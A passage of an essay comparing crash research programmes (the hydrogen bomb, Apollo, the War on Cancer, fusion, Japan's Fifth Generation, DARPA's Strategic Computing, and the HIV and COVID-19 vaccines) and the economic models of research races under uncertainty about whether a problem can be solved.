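From October 1950 to January 1951, Teller proposed one complicated repair after another, and none looked promising. On 9 March 1951, he and Ulam issued a paper with half of a new concept for using a fission explosion to set off fusion. Teller thought of the other half within a month. Los Alamos tested the concept on 1 November 1952 in an experiment called Mike, which fully succeeded.

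The idea came 402 days, or about 13 months, after Truman's order, and the test came 603 days, or just under 20 months, after the idea. Dating the idea from Teller's addition in April would lengthen the first interval by about a month and shorten the second by the same amount. With either date, the engineering took longer than the search for the idea after the order, but that search had already been going on for years.

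The two periods differed more in predictability than in length. In the autumn of 1950 nobody could have drawn up a schedule, because the laboratory did not yet know what to build. In September 1951 it proposed a test for November 1952, and it met that date even though an unforeseen difficulty in March 1952 forced a major redesign, which the staff finished at the last possible moment. Bethe thought that the test would very probably have failed if the laboratory had accepted Teller's demand to hold it four to six months earlier. As in the plutonium crisis of 1944, a team with a sound concept could find and correct the problem.

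Bethe found the new concept about as surprising as the discovery of fission had been in 1939. He argued that physicists who set out to release nuclear energy before 1939 would have worked on almost anything except radiochemistry, the field that led to fission, and that concentrated work on the Super likewise "would never have led" to the new concept. Levin and Maas use an imaginary bomb programme of 1932 to make the same point about money.

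### How controlled is the comparison?

Fitzpatrick warns against comparing the fission and fusion projects too directly, calling them "incommensurable" in many respects. The fusion project had harder physics, fewer people, no wartime deadline and, until 1950, no presidential directive. Nobody had built a plant to supply tritium as Oak Ridge and Hanford had supplied uranium and plutonium. The staff had changed too. In a memoir published by the National Security Archive, the physicist Kenneth Ford recalls that Teller, Wheeler and Lothar Nordheim were about the only senior scientists who joined the hydrogen bomb effort full time. The rest were staff who had stayed at Los Alamos, a few young physicists, and Fermi, Bethe and John von Neumann as consultants.

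These differences make it unsafe to blame the whole delay on the missing idea. A tighter comparison is between the hydrogen bomb programme just before and just after March 1951. The laboratory, the sponsor, the presidential order and nearly all the staff stayed the same, yet within about three months the General Advisory Committee went from thinking the project had no solution to giving it more money than Los Alamos had asked for. But computers were also improving quickly, and by 1952 they could do in days what would have taken months in 1947, so the speed of the later work was not due to the idea alone.

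### Were four years lost?

Teller blamed the delay on neglect. Time's *National Affairs* quotes his testimony at the 1954 government hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. He said that "just moral support" from people like Oppenheimer would have kept enough scientists at Los Alamos after the war, and that the bomb could then have come about four years earlier. He had also told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the delay was four years and five months, counted from September 1945.

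Others broadly agreed with him. According to Fitzpatrick, von Neumann and Eugene Wigner told the committee's staff that the country would have been well ahead if it had taken in 1946 the steps it took in 1950, and Wheeler called the earlier effort "shamefully inadequate". Fermi, Rabi and Bradbury were less critical. Fitzpatrick also notes, as the weapons historian Chuck Hansen had earlier, that Teller's account omits his own departure from Los Alamos in 1946 and his suggestion in 1947 to delay work on the Super for two years.

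Bethe replied that there had been no delay. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said that when Truman gave his order there was "really no clear technical program that could be followed". In his longer account he listed four requirements for a hydrogen bomb: an idea, a competent team, highly efficient fission bombs and fast computers. He argued that more staff after 1945 would have worked on the Super and might have shown by late 1949 that it would fail, but he saw no reason to think they would then have found the new concept any sooner.

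Teller's claim is right only if more effort would have produced the idea earlier and the laboratory could have used it then. Bethe is more convincing on the second condition. Four years before Mike was late 1948, and Los Alamos did not have suitable fission bombs until 1950 or 1951. His point about computers is weaker, because Soviet scientists relied largely on teams of human calculators to prepare their fusion test of August 1953. But Bethe, who chaired the American committee that analysed the results, denied that this device was a true hydrogen bomb and dated the first Soviet one to late 1955.

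It is harder to say whether more effort would have produced the idea earlier. In his 1952 memorandum, Bethe attributed the idea to a series of accidents. The laboratory happened to choose one of several possible mechanisms for the Greenhouse experiment, and studying it turned attention in a useful direction. Ulam had his part of the idea while trying to improve fission bombs. Teller then made a bold extrapolation that few others would have tried. Bethe concluded that harder work could probably not have hastened the invention, but he found it remarkable that the idea came so soon after full-scale theoretical work resumed. The timing may have been luck, or a busier laboratory may have more lucky accidents, and we can't tell which from a single discovery.

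Neither man was a neutral witness. Teller was defending his own cause. Bethe wrote his 1954 account "in some anger" and had joined the work in 1950 hoping to prove the weapon impossible, which makes his concession to Teller more persuasive. He wrote that the 1950 calculations would have led nearly every scientist to give up, and that only Teller's persistent belief in fusion weapons led to the new concept.

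### What Truman's order paid for

Ulam made the most important calculation with one assistant, outside the main effort, and Truman's order did not directly fund it. It could probably have been done for very little money in 1947. The laboratory had also almost finished the mathematics for the full machine calculation by December 1949, before Truman gave the order, and no adequate computer was available until mid-1952.

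The order did make the answer urgent, and it brought funding for much of the work that followed. The theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950, and its members confirmed and extended Ulam's results. The thinking that went into designing the Greenhouse experiment unexpectedly helped produce the new concept, which was complete by the time the experiment took place on 8 May 1951. When the idea came, Los Alamos had a larger and more experienced staff ready to develop it. Bethe thought that development would have taken considerably longer with the laboratory of a few years earlier.

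He also described a cheaper course: in 1949 the government could have intensified the theoretical work and put off any major construction. This would probably have exposed the flaw just as quickly, but it might not have produced the Greenhouse design, and it would have left the laboratory less prepared for the new concept. A crash programme begun before anyone has a workable idea can therefore save time, but only if someone later finds one. Bethe thought it would be "folly to count on" such discoveries, and he feared that officials would learn to expect them.

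### Castle Bravo

By 1954 Los Alamos had a proven concept, but its scientists could still be badly wrong about a bomb's yield, the energy it releases. On 1 March they tested a new hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a shot called Castle Bravo. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, they predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), but it reached 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives a prediction of 5 to 6 megatons and explains that the designers had not realised how much a new fuel would contribute.

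The error in Bravo's predicted yield, a factor of between two and three, was smaller than the uncertainty in the critical mass in 1943, but it was more dangerous. The scientists who advised Groves knew that their figure was rough and told him so, whereas Bravo's designers had underestimated a source of energy, and even the highest yield they predicted was far too low. The physicists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere had allowed for error by making generous assumptions about the temperature of the explosion, but that method works only if the calculation includes every process that matters.

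Bravo's fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data (2013), calls it the greatest single radiological disaster in American history. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the public outcry helped bring about the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons tests in space, under water and in the atmosphere.

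## What happened to crash programmes in fields without an agreed theory?

Bethe's fear that officials would come to expect discoveries on demand had some basis. In the half-century after the first hydrogen bomb, governments set dates for conquering cancer, generating electricity from fusion, building intelligent computers and testing an HIV vaccine, and missed every one. Two other large efforts, the Apollo moon landings and the COVID-19 vaccines, reached their main goals about as quickly as their sponsors had hoped. How well each problem was specified explains much of the difference in results, and money and the speed of trials explain some of the rest.

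### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Anyone would be able to tell whether that had happened. Engineers could use Newton's mechanics to work out the route and the speeds, and from these how much fuel each ton of cargo needed.

Apollo's engineers still had a good deal to learn. They disagreed until 1962 about whether to land the whole spacecraft or only a small module. Until the unmanned Surveyor 1 landed on the Moon in 1966, some scientists feared that deep dust would swallow a lander. But a design study could settle the first question, and a probe the second. Astronauts landed in July 1969. The programme cost about $25 billion, against an initial estimate of about $20 billion by NASA's administrator, a far smaller overrun than the Manhattan Project's. According to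 Levin and Maas, each of the two programmes took about 0.4% of the American economy at its peak.

The spacecraft had more than seven million parts, and all of them had to work together. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) argue that managers can plan a system like this because every component either exists or is close to existing. If one component falls behind, extra money will usually get it back on schedule. They think research is different because its components still have to be invented, and no plan can specify in advance how inventions will fit together.

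### The War on Cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon called for an effort against cancer like those that had split the atom and reached the Moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. Some supporters had hoped for a cure by 1976, the bicentennial of American independence. The budget of the National Cancer Institute, the federal agency in charge, rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $1 billion in 1980.

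Doctors at the time could cut tumours out, irradiate them or poison them, but nobody knew what made a cell cancerous. One popular theory was that viruses caused cancer, and the institute had been running a large programme to find these viruses since the 1960s. The biologist Sol Spiegelman warned that an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's law of gravity.

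Congress nevertheless wanted researchers to work as though the tasks were already clear. *Technology policy and global warming*, by Mowery, Nelson and Martin, reports that Congress pressed administrators to use contracts, which specify products and dates. The usual alternative was the research grant, which suits work whose objectives are hard to define in advance.

Cancer turned out to be hundreds of diseases with different genetic causes. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until about 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. The search for viruses that cause human cancer found few. But by studying a chicken virus, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and their colleagues showed in 1976 that its cancer-causing gene had come from a normal gene in healthy cells. This gave researchers the beginnings of the theory they had lacked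 in 1971. Imatinib, a drug that blocks the product of one faulty gene and controls one type of leukaemia, reached American patients in 2001, thirty years after the Act.

### Controlled fusion

Physicists who wanted to generate electricity from fusion started from a much stronger position. They knew the reactions from work on the hydrogen bomb. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated how hot and dense the fuel must be, and how long it must hold its heat, for a reactor to produce more energy than it consumes. So physicists had a test for success and several key quantities before governments had spent most of the money.

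Fusion researchers could not predict how their fuel would behave. At the temperatures fusion requires, the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles, which most designs hold in place with magnetic fields. Turbulence in the plasma let heat escape much faster than early calculations had suggested. Physicists knew the laws of electromagnetism and motion that govern every particle in a plasma, but they could not solve the equations for so many particles at once. To be useful, a governing theory has to predict how a design will perform, and knowing the fundamental laws doesn't guarantee that.

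The success test also took skill to apply. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had produced neutrons, which fusion releases, and the head of the laboratory said he was 90% certain that they came from fusion. Within months the scientists found that most of the neutrons came from something else and withdrew the claim.

In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration fusion power plant around the turn of the century, but never provided the money. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target that had received 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to customers.

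Supporters of fusion can fairly say that nobody has tried a crash programme. Levin and Maas put the cost of ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, at just under $2 billion a year, shared among several countries. Matching Apollo's peak share of the American economy would take $80 billion a year. Fusion is therefore better evidence of how a hard problem fares under slow funding than under a crash programme.

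### Japan's Fifth Generation and the programmes it provoked

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. According to Creative Computing (1984), the government planned to spend about $450 million on intelligent machines that could converse with people, and expected industry to match or even double that amount. The designers' two main techniques were parallel processing, in which many processors work on a task at once, and logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. Nobody had a theory of how deriving conclusions this way would enable a computer to understand a conversation, and there was no agreed test for whether a computer was intelligent.

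The planners recognised some of this uncertainty. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, they divided the work into three stages, planned each in detail only at the end of the one before, and made the budget depend on what researchers had achieved. The project produced a working parallel computer with its own operating system. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at about 100 young engineers.

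In June 1992 the New York Times reported that Japan's Fifth Generation project was ending without having met many of its goals or produced technology that the country's computer industry wanted (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The computer industry had changed direction during the decade, and Japan's habit of staying with a long-term plan, usually a strength, had become a liability. The government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

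Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) defend the project in *Japan's technology policy*, arguing that industrial competitiveness was never the goal and that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the international community. This doesn't fit well with the publicity of 1981, but the project had no agreed end point by which to settle the matter, so supporters could call it successful research while critics called it a failed product.

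Other governments started their own programmes without waiting for a definition. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven recalls that government delegations to the project's conference concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and might come to lead the world in computer products. The European Commission responded with the ESPRIT programme and Britain with the Alvey programme. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and the Defense Department began a large programme of its own.

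Robert Kahn, who ran computer research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), wrote the first version of the American proposal in September 1982. He justified it by noting that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology, and that Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade. Neither fact showed that intelligent machines were within reach. Roland and Shiman report that in the next version, in May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival, although the technical aims were much the same. They add that researchers found the Japanese project useful for getting money out of the government. Frisch and Peierls's uranium estimate of 1940 was badly wrong, but other physicists could check it, whereas American officials in 1982 had only Japan's budget and reputation to go on.

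### Strategic Computing

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost just over $1 billion. Its planners wanted machines that would carry out ten billion instructions a second and could see, hear, speak and think like a person. Kahn drew the plan as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make faster computers possible, these would run AI software, and the software would serve military applications at the top.

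Kahn and his superior, Robert Cooper, disagreed about whether the work could be scheduled. Kahn compared it to Lewis and Clark's expedition, saying they would not have needed to go if they had known what they would find. Cooper wanted dates, milestones and named military products because he did not think Congress would fund the work without them. The final plan contained both Kahn's pyramid and a timeline of the kind NASA used for Apollo, which Roland and Shiman consider incompatible. Under Kahn's scheme, researchers would improve the technology and see which applications became possible, while under Cooper's, work on the applications would drive improvements in the technology.

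The programme included the applications Cooper wanted, among them a driverless military vehicle, a computerised assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. DARPA cancelled the first two before they had met their goals. The vehicle depended on computer vision, and nobody found a method that could reliably turn millions of measurements into a coherent picture of a scene. The programme also relied on a general-purpose expert system, which is software that applies rules collected from human specialists. Researchers built useful expert systems for particular tasks but never built a general one. The navy received two working planning systems. Roland and Shiman also mention a claim that software for planning military transport was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of the AI spending.

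By the late 1980s DARPA's managers had largely given up on machine intelligence and were pursuing very fast parallel computers for scientific calculations. They made great progress on these computers. Speed was easy to measure, and engineers knew several ways to increase it.

Levin and Maas write that DARPA "effectively misjudged that it was on the runway". That description fits the programme's timeline, but it is less fair to Kahn. His plan of May 1983 gave target dates for faster computers, but he resisted saying in advance exactly which applications the research would lead to, or when. Some of the firms that Cooper consulted also doubted that the research was ready to apply. The schedule was confident partly because DARPA had to promise results to win $1 billion from Congress. Roland and Shiman have no obvious reason to flatter or condemn the programme. DARPA commissioned their history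 and then withdrew its support, and they never gained full access to its records.

### Two vaccines

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus later named HIV. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, though people often remember her as promising a finished vaccine. An American trial began in 1987, but more than forty years after her announcement no regulator has licensed an HIV vaccine.

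Her optimism was reasonable at the time. Vaccine makers had a standard method: they exposed the immune system to a killed or weakened microbe, or a piece of one. It had worked against polio and measles, and a hepatitis B vaccine had reached the American market only a few years before. But the method usually relies on many people recovering from an infection and becoming immune, so that a vaccine can imitate their response. Almost nobody clears HIV, so researchers had no natural recovery to copy and didn't know which immune response would protect people.

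Three other features of HIV make the task harder. It inserts its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects, where they can lie dormant, so a vaccine has very little time to act. It mutates so quickly that many variants circulate even within one patient. Sugar molecules also cover much of its surface protein and hide it from the antibodies that the immune system uses to recognise invaders.

Scientists facing the coronavirus in January 2020 had far more to work with. Most patients recovered, which showed that the immune system could defeat the virus. Studies of two related viruses, SARS and MERS, had already identified the spike protein on the virus's surface as the right target for a vaccine. In 2017 researchers had published a small change to the MERS spike that holds it in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Vaccine designers could make the same change to the new virus's spike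 as soon as they had the virus's genetic sequence. They could deliver the instructions for making the spike as messenger RNA, a method companies had been developing for years.

Chinese scientists published the sequence in January. The first volunteer received a dose of Moderna's vaccine in March, and Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine in December. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, committed more than $10 billion, backed several different kinds of vaccine and paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. Groves had hedged in the same way with his enrichment plants. The programme succeeded scientifically but fell far short of its production forecast. It had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but manufacturers had released only about 64 million by the end of that month.

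The comparison between the HIV and COVID-19 vaccines is imperfect, because the COVID-19 effort had more money and 36 more years of biology behind it. But newer tools have not solved the problem for HIV. Researchers had begun testing messenger RNA vaccines against it in people by 2022, and they still have to find out how to produce a protective response.

### The cases on five components

The table scores each problem, as it stood at the start of the programme, on the five components of a well-specified problem. The scores are judgements made with hindsight.

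| Case | Success test | Governing theory | Key quantities | Separable sub-problems | Production function | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 1961 | High | High | High | High | Partial | Moon landing in 1969 |
| War on Cancer, 1971 | Partial | Low | Low | Partial | Low | No general cure; much better biology |
| Controlled fusion, 1950s | High | Partial | High | Partial | Low | No power plant |
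| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Low | Low | Low | Partial | Low | Research computers; main goals missed |
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Partial | Low | Low | Partial | Low | Fast computers; general machine intelligence missed |
| HIV vaccine, 1984 | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | No licensed vaccine |
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Vaccines within a year |

The two programmes that reached their goals, the atomic bomb and the COVID-19 vaccines, had a theory that could predict whether a design would work, and tasks that teams could carry out at the same time. Fusion and the HIV vaccine also had a clear test of success, so having such a test does not distinguish the successes from the failures. The successful programmes did not need every number in advance. Nobody knew the critical mass precisely in 1942, and nobody knew in January 2020 what level of antibodies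 would protect people.

Hindsight makes the scores look more certain than they were. People can be wrong about how well they understand a problem, and sometimes only a failed attempt corrects them. In 1984 many experts would have given the theory behind an HIV vaccine a high score, because the standard method had worked so often. Kahn likewise believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and he was largely right about the first two.

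### When the goal is widespread use

People often call for a programme against climate change on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Mowery and colleagues raised a different objection to these models in *Research Policy* in 2010. They argued that such a climate programme would be a mistake, although they agreed that the problem was urgent and that governments should support new technology.

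Their main point is that low-carbon technology has different customers from the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket. The American government paid for the bomb and the rocket and was their only user, so it could accept almost any cost and did not have to persuade anyone else to adopt them. Companies and households around the world have to buy and operate low-carbon technology, which usually replaces something that already works. New technologies tend to be expensive and unreliable at first, and improve as people use them. Buyers also have little reason to switch while the price of fossil fuels leaves out the damage from emissions. A central laboratory that delivered a working device would therefore solve only part of the problem. Barrett (2009) likewise wrote that no single technology, deployed by a single government, could solve climate change.

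Mowery and colleagues prefer other American precedents. Public agricultural research was spread across the states, and advisers helped farmers adopt the results, although the system favoured short-term problems and was slow to take up biotechnology. In computing, several federal agencies supported competing approaches, and military buyers paid high prices for early semiconductors and computers while manufacturers learned to make them better and more cheaply. The American computer network ARPANET's advantage over its French and British counterparts came largely from the size and variety of its early membership.

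This argument also applies to fields with an agreed theory. Physicists understood solar cells well in 2010, and most of the remaining work was to make them cheap and get people to install them. Prices fell steeply over the following decade as subsidised markets grew, much as one would expect from the argument. The argument also adds a condition missing from the five components, which is that a crash programme suits a goal that is complete when one sponsor has a working device. Vaccines are an intermediate case, because millions of people have to accept them, but governments could guarantee a market by placing huge orders in advance.

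### How much do these cases prove?

Apollo and the Manhattan Project are famous because they worked, so they are an unfair sample of well-specified projects. The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, had a detailed design and a sound theory, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after the government had spent about $2 billion. The failures above are also famous cases. A proper test would list every large research programme at its start, score how well specified each one was before the outcome was known, and then count the successes. The seven cases here were chosen afterwards, so they are a poor substitute for that test.

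The programmes also differed greatly in funding. Strategic Computing spent about $100 million a year, roughly 0.002% of the American economy in the late 1980s. Apollo's share peaked at about 0.4%, two hundred times larger. Even the National Cancer Institute's $1 billion in 1980 was less than a tenth of Apollo's peak share. None of the four poorly specified programmes, nor fusion, had funding on Apollo's scale, so their record cannot show what would happen if a government spent 0.4% of national income on a problem without a theory.

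Several of the "failed" programmes also produced valuable science. French and American researchers identified HIV within about three years of the first reports of AIDS, using methods developed in the hunt for cancer viruses. The government laboratory that helped design Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine had opened to find an HIV vaccine, and networks built for HIV trials helped test the new COVID-19 vaccines. In Japan, the Fifth Generation project trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers, according to the New York Times. An outside evaluation, *Report on FGCS Project*, predicted that Japanese industry would rely heavily on their skills when it began to build parallel computers.

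These benefits are real, but they are weak evidence for crash programmes, because ordinary research grants also produce unexpected results. They should be compared with what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen's review of Roland and Shiman's book, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI. By-products are also of little use to a competitor in a race, because rivals may get much of the benefit, as they could have when Japan gave its software away.

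### Can trials take the place of theory?

Some technologies worked long before anyone could fully explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of heat engines until 1824. Newcomen could draw on some science, since experimenters in the previous century had shown that air has weight and that a vacuum can do work. But for over a hundred years engineers improved the engine mostly by building, measuring and copying, which brought large gains, but only over generations. They had an excellent measure of success in the amount of water an engine raised per bushel of coal. From 1811 mine engineers in Cornwall published these figures regularly, so everyone could see which designs were better.

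Trial and error can make much faster progress when each trial is cheap and quick. In 1901 the Wright brothers found that published figures for wing lift were unreliable, so they built a small wind tunnel and tested many wing shapes. They spent about $1,000 of their own money before their first powered flight in December 1903. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had received $50,000 from the War Department for a full-sized aircraft. It crashed on launch twice that autumn, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Langley learned far less from his two expensive attempts than the Wrights did from their tunnel and gliders.

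In the 1960s doctors found combinations of drugs that could cure some children with acute leukaemia, although they did not know what caused the disease. Blood and bone marrow samples showed within weeks whether a treatment was working, so doctors could try one combination after another. This success raised hopes that the same approach would work on other cancers. For many solid tumours, however, doctors needed years to find out whether a treatment had prolonged patients' lives.

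The speed of trials also accounts for part of the difference between the COVID-19 and HIV vaccines, because a team that needs several years to test each idea cannot make much use of trial and error. Pfizer's COVID-19 trial enrolled about 43,000 people. In less than four months, 170 of them had developed the disease, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the vaccine had reduced cases by 1 − 8/162, or 95%. The most encouraging HIV vaccine trial, in Thailand, followed about 16,000 people for three years or more. It recorded 74 infections in the placebo group and 51 in the vaccine group, a reduction of 31%. Researchers in South Africa later tested an adapted version of that vaccine and stopped giving it in 2020 after finding no protection.

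HIV drugs progressed much more quickly than vaccines. By the mid-1990s a blood test could show within weeks how far a drug had reduced the amount of virus in a patient, and from 1996 combinations of drugs turned the infection into a manageable condition for people who could get them. But the drugs had known targets, the enzymes that the virus uses to reproduce, so researchers were using fast trials alongside a theory, not in place of one.

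DARPA's Strategic Computing programme allows a comparison between speech recognition and computer vision. From the late 1980s DARPA gave all its speech recognition teams the same recordings at annual meetings and compared their accuracy. By the autumn of 1989 one system could recognise a vocabulary of a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, at close to normal speed. Roland and Shiman judge that speech research met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, although in 1990 the systems still could not handle noisy surroundings or natural grammar. Vision research had still produced no breakthrough by 1990, when a manager was trying to set up a standard system in which researchers could combine their work. Vision may have been the harder problem, so the common test may not fully explain why speech research made more progress.

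Trial and error can substitute for theory when trials are quick and cheap and partial success can be measured. An engine that burns slightly less coal is worth copying, and when a speech system makes fewer errors, its designers can tell which change helped. An experimenter who learns only that the latest attempt failed doesn't know what to improve. Even where trials work well, a sponsor can't tell from them how many more will be needed, so they are a poor basis for a deadline.

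Stephen Squires, who ran the computer design work in Strategic Computing, managed this uncertainty better than most. He gave new ideas small budgets and increased them only as each project showed that it could work on a larger scale. He also preferred to change one component of a system at a time, so that engineers could see the effect of each change. This method helped produce very fast parallel computers but not machine intelligence, for which Squires had no comparable measure.

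## How does uncertainty about the problem change the way rivals compete?

Economists have studied this question mostly through models of patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to succeed gets the patent. Each firm decides how much to spend on research, knowing that its rivals face the same decision. In the simplest models, the firms know that the invention is possible and how likely they are to make it in any given year. Later models drop one or both of these assumptions, and the rivals behave quite differently.

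### A race with known odds

The standard model gives each research programme a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. With a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, a programme has a 63% chance of succeeding within five years and takes five years on average. Two independent programmes have a combined rate of 0.4, which gives an 86% chance that at least one succeeds within five years and an average wait of two and a half years for the first success.

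If the rate of success is constant, researchers learn nothing from failure. A team that has failed for ten years has the same chance of succeeding next year as a team that has just started. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is not really a race, because nobody can pull ahead.

Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* gives the 1970s race to make human insulin by genetic engineering as an example that fits such models fairly well. The race had four stages, and people thought each was feasible, although nobody knew how long any of them would take. His contrasting example is cold fusion. In 1989 two scientists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced fusion energy at room temperature. Other laboratories hurried to repeat the experiment, but most failed, and research fell to a low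 level. These researchers didn't know whether cold fusion was possible, or how long it would take to achieve if it was.

### When the problem may have no solution

Suppose that experts give a problem a 50% chance of being solvable. If it is, each programme has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, and if it isn't, the rate is zero. A year without success is more likely if the problem is unsolvable, so every such year should lower the experts' confidence. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. If p is the initial belief that the problem is solvable, then after t years of failure by n programmes

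belief = p × e^(−0.2nt) ÷ [p × e^(−0.2nt) + (1 − p)].

After five years with one programme, belief has fallen from 50% to 27%, since e^(−1) is about 0.37. With two programmes it has fallen to 12%, because each learns from the other's failures as well as its own. The table also shows the results for a starting belief of 99%, the chance James Chadwick gave in 1941 for an explosive reaction in pure uranium-235.

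| Years without success | Start at 50%, one programme | Start at 50%, two programmes | Start at 99%, one programme | Start at 99%, two programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 45% | 40% | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 27% | 12% | 97% | 93% |
| 10 | 12% | 2% | 93% | 64% |

A team working on a well-specified problem starts out nearly 100% confident that success is possible and stays that confident for years, so it can reasonably treat a failure as bad luck or bad engineering and try again.

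As firms lose confidence that a problem can be solved, research may stop being worth its cost. Suppose the prize is worth $1 billion and a programme costs $70 million a year. If a firm sees a 50% chance that the problem is solvable, its expected gain from another year of work is roughly 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $100 million, so the programme is worth running. The gain falls to $70 million when that chance drops to 35%, which happens after about three years without success for a lone programme and about a year and a half for two competing programmes. If the problem is in fact solvable, there is a 54% chance that they will have given up without solving it. A firm that was certain the problem was solvable would expect to gain $200 million a year and would never give up.

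In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, Malueg and Tsutsui (1997) built a full model of rivals who grow more pessimistic as time passes without success, cut their research spending and may leave the race. (The abstract on EconPapers misprints "without success" as "with success".) Hussain points out that firms leave in this model only because staying in the race has a fixed cost. Without one, they would keep cutting their spending without leaving.

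In Hussain's model, a firm's effort equals the effort it would make if it were certain a solution existed, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to there being one. An extra rival makes every firm work harder at first, but firms then grow pessimistic faster, and each ends up working less than it would have with fewer rivals. Hussain also finds that effort eventually settles at a low, steady level, which he compares with the persistence of cold fusion research. This result depends on the assumption that firms discount future costs but not the future prize. If the prize lost value at the same rate, effort would keep falling towards zero.

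These models also assume that researchers know how fast they would succeed if the problem were solvable. In a poorly specified field they seldom know this, so five years of failure may mean only that the work is slow. This should make people revise their beliefs more gradually than in the table, and it allows an optimist, as Teller was about the hydrogen bomb, to keep working.

### A rival's success is also news

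If one programme solves the problem, everyone becomes certain that it is solvable. In a winner-take-all race, this news comes too late to help the losers. But many projects have visible stages, and a rival may complete one while others can still win.

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, showed that a rival's progress is both bad and good news for a firm. It puts the rival ahead, which lowers the firm's chance of winning, but it also suggests that the work is easier than the firm had thought. In Choi's words, "If you can do that, why not me?" Earlier models left out this encouragement because they assumed that firms already knew the odds of success.

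A two-stage race shows how large each effect can be. Suppose two equally able teams must complete both stages, and the only doubt is whether the first stage is possible. Neither team gives up. After five years without success, they believe there is a 12% chance that the first stage is possible, so each team has a 6% chance of winning. Then one team completes the first stage. The other team now knows that the stage is possible, but to win it must first complete that stage before its rival completes the second. It has a 50% chance of doing so, and would then have an even chance of winning the second stage. Its overall chance of winning is therefore 25%, about four times what it was.

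If both teams had known from the start that the first stage was possible, the same event would have cut the follower's chance from 50% to 25%. In this example, the rival's progress raises the follower's chance if the follower's initial belief that the stage is possible is below 50%, and lowers it if that belief is above 50%. So a rival's success mainly sets the follower back on a well-specified problem, but on a doubtful one the follower may gain more from added confidence than it loses by falling behind. Choi suggests that the model may also help explain why firms sometimes shelve their innovations, presumably because using one would encourage competitors.

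### Not knowing how far away the goal is

Researchers may be sure that a goal exists but not know how much work it requires. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, studied a single firm in this position. If the firm does know how much work is required, it should start slowly and spend more as it gets closer to the goal, because a dollar spent later costs less in today's terms. If it did not discount the future, it would spend at a steady rate.

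When a firm doesn't know how far it is from its goal, its effort should rise and fall with the project's current value. Effort rises if each unsuccessful step makes the goal look closer, as when a searcher has nearly run out of places to look. If unsuccessful steps make the goal look farther away, the firm should slow down and perhaps stop. When an important experiment might complete the project, effort builds up beforehand and drops suddenly if the result is disappointing.

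Grossman and Shapiro found that a firm always prefers a project of unknown length to one whose known length equals the unknown project's average. Suppose a prize is worth $100 million and each unit of progress costs $10 million. A project known to need eight units yields a profit of $20 million. Another project is equally likely to need two units or fourteen, which also averages eight. The firm spends $20 million on the first two units. If that completes the project, it makes a profit of $80 million. If not, the remaining twelve units would cost more than the prize is worth, so the firm stops and loses $20 million. Its average profit is $30 million.

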